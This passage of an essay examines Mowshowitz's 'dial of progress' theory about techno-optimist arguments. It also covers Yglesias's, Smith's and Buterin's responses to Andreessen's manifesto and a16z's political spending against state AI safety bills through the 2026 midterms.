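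The calculation also assumes that delay lowers the risk, which is harder to establish than any of these numbers. A year's delay helps if researchers use it to find better ways to control AI, or if governments use it to agree on rules. It does nothing if everyone stops and then carries on as before, and it could raise the risk if only the most careful companies stop. In October 2023 Mowshowitz thought the leading companies' safety policies were mostly promises to work out the details later. He also hadn't seen any plan for using AI to solve the control problem that he expected to work. If he was right, a pause was more urgent, but a single year was less likely to be enough.

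## Whether one can favour technology and want limits on AI

A person could accept that calculation and still refuse to argue for limits in public, for fear that doing so would harm technology in general. Mowshowitz suspects that Andreessen reasons roughly this way. Mowshowitz set out the idea in his June 2023 essay "The Dial of Progress", published four months before the manifesto.

Hundreds of AI researchers and company heads had just signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The economist Tyler Cowen criticised it, and a week after it appeared Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World". Mowshowitz considered both men highly intelligent and well-meaning, but thought their arguments bizarrely poor. In his essay, he tries to explain why such people would argue so badly.

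### The dial of progress

His theory is that both men think public debate can't handle nuance. On this view, society has a single dial for how freely people can try new things, whether in housing, energy, medicine or AI, and every public argument turns it a little. Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone may want one narrow exception, but voters and officials conclude that technology is dangerous and respond with more permits and delays everywhere. Their AI rules protect established companies and hinder useful products without reducing the danger. A person who believes this will cheer for progress as loudly as possible, and will care more about how an argument affects the public mood than about whether it is true.

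Mowshowitz found a clear statement of this view in a March 2020 exchange between Robin Hanson and Cowen. Hanson had suggested letting small groups catch COVID-19 on purpose, in isolation, to control the pace of infections. Cowen treated this as close to letting the virus spread. When Hanson protested, Cowen answered that governments can send only very blunt messages, so the public would confuse permission for Hanson's plan with permission to stop being careful.

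This reasoning can lead a thoughtful person to oppose a sound argument for limits on AI. Suppose a campaign has a probability p of producing the narrow rule its supporters want, which would do an amount of good b. Otherwise it turns the dial down and does an amount of harm h. The campaign is worthwhile only if

p × b > (1 − p) × h

With p at 10%, the narrow rule has to do more than nine times as much good as the general slowdown does harm. Even a rule that prevents extinction may not pass this test, because in the theory as Mowshowitz describes it, civilisation also perishes if the dial goes down far enough, so h is enormous too. The formula isn't his, but it shows that believers in the dial are wrong to keep quiet if narrow rules are easier to win than they think, or if one campaign barely moves the dial.

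Mowshowitz thinks the theory is partly true. He answers that nuance is scarce and that people can produce more of it by insisting on it. During the pandemic, the public argument was mostly between doing more and doing less, yet over time people became more sensible about masks, cleaning surfaces and meeting outdoors. He credits those who supported the sensible version of a measure and opposed the dumb version, calling them "the reason there's any incentive to choose the sensible versions of things". He also thinks that only carefully designed measures can prevent extinction, and that nobody can design them if both sides use arguments merely as weapons.

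He proposed several trades between the camps. People worried about AI would argue harder for progress in other fields, as he already does, and believers in the dial would shift more of their effort to those fields. Those worried about AI could also concentrate on persuading companies and officials in private, in return for private support. Or they could ask for less of a slowdown and more spending on solutions. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had suggested spending about as much on keeping AI safe as on making it more capable.

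Mowshowitz's October comments on the manifesto don't depend on the theory that Andreessen believes in one dial. Mowshowitz argued that some technologies are exceptions, and Andreessen's reasons for denying this don't affect whether it is true. The manifesto does read as if Andreessen believes in one dial, since it treats sustainability, risk management and existential risk as names for a single campaign.

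### What readers objected to

Several readers thought Mowshowitz was too generous. One commenter on his Substack thought Cowen and especially Andreessen had more likely chosen their conclusions before looking at the arguments, as people often do. Another suggested that an investor who called for AI regulation would worry his own investors, who want him to pursue the highest profits. A third asked how the theory fits Andreessen's record on housing. In 2022, two years after writing "It's Time to Build", he and his wife objected in writing to plans for more multifamily housing in Atherton, the rich Californian town where they lived.

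Cowen also fits the theory awkwardly, because he makes careful distinctions on subjects such as immigration. Mowshowitz replied that the theory allows some nuance, and that Cowen rightly fears a backlash if supporters of immigration go too far. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both blunt and careful arguments now fit it.

The objections to the dial itself are stronger. One reader pointed out that most people already accept limits on superweapons and don't think of such weapons as progress. Another noted that society slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping everything else. The same reader added that if people can't handle more than one dial, they should turn it down, because a species that can't tell dangerous inventions from safe ones won't survive increasingly powerful ones. Andreessen would need to answer this last argument even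 if the dial theory were true.

Another reader accepted much of the theory but drew the opposite conclusion to Mowshowitz's. The reader argued that progress in housing or energy requires many reluctant people to cooperate, whereas someone can advance software from a basement. AI would then be the one field where progress can still happen despite the general fear of risk, and so the last that should get new rules. Mowshowitz had guessed that Andreessen and Cowen thought something similar.

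Later events in California are strong evidence against the theory. In 2025 the state senator Scott Wiener got two bills through the legislature, one that slightly restrained AI and another that made it easier to build homes. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and SB 79 allows taller apartment buildings near busy public transport stops. The governor, Gavin Newsom, signed both within two weeks of each other.

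The American public has also become more supportive of nuclear power and more concerned about AI. Gallup found that the share of Americans who favour nuclear power rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. Pew found that the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% to 50% over part of that period. In 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up reactor licensing, while state legislatures were drafting AI rules.

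People who believe in the dial can point to the local votes of November 2026, when Americans sided against AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Refusing a building permit is a crude way to deal with dangerous AI, because the company can build elsewhere and the vote doesn't change how it tests its models. Many voters were probably thinking of electricity bills and water. So public worry about AI can produce crude rules, as Cowen feared, but it hasn't spread to technology as a whole.

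### Yglesias, Smith and Buterin

Matthew Yglesias's reply to the manifesto, "The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy", argues that although technology has been very good on the whole, it doesn't follow that each new technology is good. Yglesias can therefore want faster growth and still make an exception of AI. His logic is right, but it doesn't show how to recognise an exception in advance, and opponents of nuclear power also thought they had found one. Mowshowitz's argument about AI suggests a stricter test, which is whether people could recover from the worst mistake and learn from it. Reactors and most drugs pass that test, but AI more capable than people might not.

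Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto and restated its optimism in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. He separates positive optimism, roughly the expectation that technology will advance quickly, from normative optimism, roughly the expectation that the results will be good. Smith wants faster progress in all areas of technology and gives governments a larger part in it than Andreessen does, through research funding and industrial policy. He didn't see AI as an exception in 2023, and had argued that March that large language models were not going to destroy the human race. His disagreement with Yglesias and Mowshowitz was therefore mainly about how dangerous AI is, since a person can accept Yglesias's logic and still think chatbots are harmless.

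Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the most detailed answer in November 2023. He shares Andreessen's view that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does serious harm. But he thinks AI is different because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses humans. He proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up the technologies that help people protect themselves, so that attackers and would-be dictators lose their advantage.

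In an interview with Wiblin and Harris, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration* (2024), Buterin sorted defensive technologies into four groups. The first is large-scale physical defence, such as fortifications and satellite internet that keeps working in a disaster. The second is defence against disease, such as faster vaccine development and cleaner indoor air. The other two are computer security and tools that help people judge what is true. He rejected slowing or pausing AI.

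This approach avoids much of the problem with the dial, because its supporters can ask for more technology without sounding gloomy. It works best against people who misuse AI. Better vaccines would help if a terrorist used a model to design a virus, but they would help less against an AI that plans better than its opponents and can look for a weakness nobody has covered. Many tools also help both defenders and attackers. For example, a program that finds security flaws is useful to thieves as well as to the engineers who fix them.

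Another difficulty is that AI might arrive before the defences do. Buterin took this seriously in his January 2025 update, which *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025) presents as a review of the idea's first year. By then he thought superintelligent AI could be as little as five years away. Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that he had concluded that accelerating the good technologies would not be enough.

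Vitalik Buterin suggested making people legally liable for harm done by the AI they use, deploy or develop. If that proved too weak, he would favour a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need fresh approval every week from several international bodies. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so that no government could switch off only its rivals' chips. This was a change from a year earlier, when he had rejected a pause, but he still wanted most technology to advance faster.

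### What a16z did about AI rules

In December 2023, two months after the manifesto, Horowitz announced that Andreessen's firm, a16z, would support candidates who favoured an optimistic future built on technology and oppose those who wanted to choke off important technologies. He called the firm a one-issue voter. This position is close to Mowshowitz's dial in that it treats technology as a single issue.

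The firm gave a fuller explanation the next summer in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), which calls bad government policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech", its name for startups. A large company can hire lawyers to deal with a complicated rule, but a startup often can't. Andreessen has also said that Biden administration officials told him in 2024 that they expected a few big companies to control AI under close government supervision. If he understood them correctly, he had good reason to be alarmed, whatever he thought about the risk of extinction from AI.

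There is evidence that rules can hurt small companies in this way. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied apps in Google's store after Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been careless with people's data, but a fall that large probably also deprived users of some good products.

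a16z's first big fight over AI was against SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill of Wiener's. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, and the state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and a model caused a disaster. The firm argued that this would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to download and modify, because they might have to answer for what strangers did with them. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Mowshowitz had supported it and written long guides to it, partly to correct what he considered false claims by its opponents.

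In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In *AI #123*, his weekly post from July 2025, Mowshowitz called the ban "insane" and wrote that it had come dangerously close to becoming law.

In August 2025, a16z and others in the industry started Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that it began with $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who wanted stricter rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. The network wants light regulation and one national set of rules that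 overrides state laws. Stan's earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (July 2026), described blocking state rules as the donors' chief aim.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on safety plans and incident reports for the largest AI developers. When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, the network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and a rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without weakening support for his cause in that seat.

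The network became more cautious after that. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most the network spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Her Democratic opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

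### A single dial, money or a considered view

If the founders believed in a single dial for all progress, they should have fought restrictions in every field, but their election money went mainly to AI and cryptocurrency. a16z is a leading funder of Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency super PAC, which spent $154.5 million in the 2026 elections, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). All the AI super PACs together spent $79 million. Neither founder has spent anything comparable on housing or nuclear power. In July 2024 both said they would back Donald Trump, whose administration then proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Someone who wanted progress in every field would have had to see that proposal as a serious setback.

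Andreessen's firm, a16z, has also published finer distinctions than someone who sees progress as a single dial should want. In its *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder who posts as @BasedBeffJezos, debate whether anyone can or should steer AI. The single-dial theory explains the manifesto's rhetoric better than it explains what Andreessen has done since.

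Commercial interest predicts the spending much better, because a16z has invested heavily in both AI and cryptocurrency. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, describes 18 of the firm's investments, including a company that runs fake social media accounts for advertisers. He argues that the partners want to write the rules for businesses they profit from. But many of his examples would break rules about fraud or child protection, which are separate from rules about extinction. They are better evidence that the firm tolerates some unpleasant businesses than of why it opposed SB 1047.

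Besides backing small companies, a16z owns shares in OpenAI and has invested in other developers of advanced models, some of them worth billions of dollars. "Little Tech" therefore describes only some of the businesses that a16z's political work protects.

Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that Trump has since turned against the AI industry, and that the founders really wanted access and power. That is possible, but people with a sincere view about AI policy would also want access to the president.

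Someone who has carefully concluded that AI rules do harm should still support some rules and oppose others. a16z's record partly fits this. Its policy staff say that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, and leave the development of models alone. When California passed SB 53, the firm's head of government affairs praised the parts that took account of startups but objected that the law still regulated development. The complaint about state laws is also fair, since legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and a small company can't follow fifty sets of rules.

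Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite distinction. In *AI #88*, from October 2024, he opposed a bill that put requirements on "high-risk" uses of AI because he thought it would greatly reduce AI's benefits and probably make the important dangers worse. Under such a law, a hospital or a bank might have to file paperwork before using an ordinary model, while the company building the world's most powerful system carried on as before. He would rather regulate the few companies at the frontier. He summarized his view of the Trump administration's AI plan in the title of *The AI Action Plan Has Good Marginal Proposals But Terrible Rhetoric* (2025). He can evidently support some AI policies and oppose others without turning against technology.

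Punishing harmful uses works when somebody misuses a model, but not when the model itself causes the disaster. Like liability, it also comes too late to prevent extinction. So a16z's position is reasonable for someone confident that AI will stay under control, but it depends on that premise, which Mowshowitz disputes.

The firm has also gone further than its stated reasons support. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all placed their main duties on the largest developers, which spares most startups. Publishing a safety plan costs little compared with training a model, which weakens a16z's possible reply that startups building on those developers' models would share the cost. The firm also supported the 2025 ban, which would have blocked many state rules without replacing them with a national standard. It would have had less reason to do so if it objected only to badly designed rules.

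Andreessen's belief is probably sincere, though it is also profitable for him. He had praised markets and criticised regulation for years, and nothing suggests he is pretending. But his financial interest explains why a16z spent so much on these two technologies, and it gives him little reason to look for the exception that Yglesias and Mowshowitz describe.

The same suspicion applies to the other side. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic, which sells AI models and could gain from rules that smaller competitors struggle to meet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million, and the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections.
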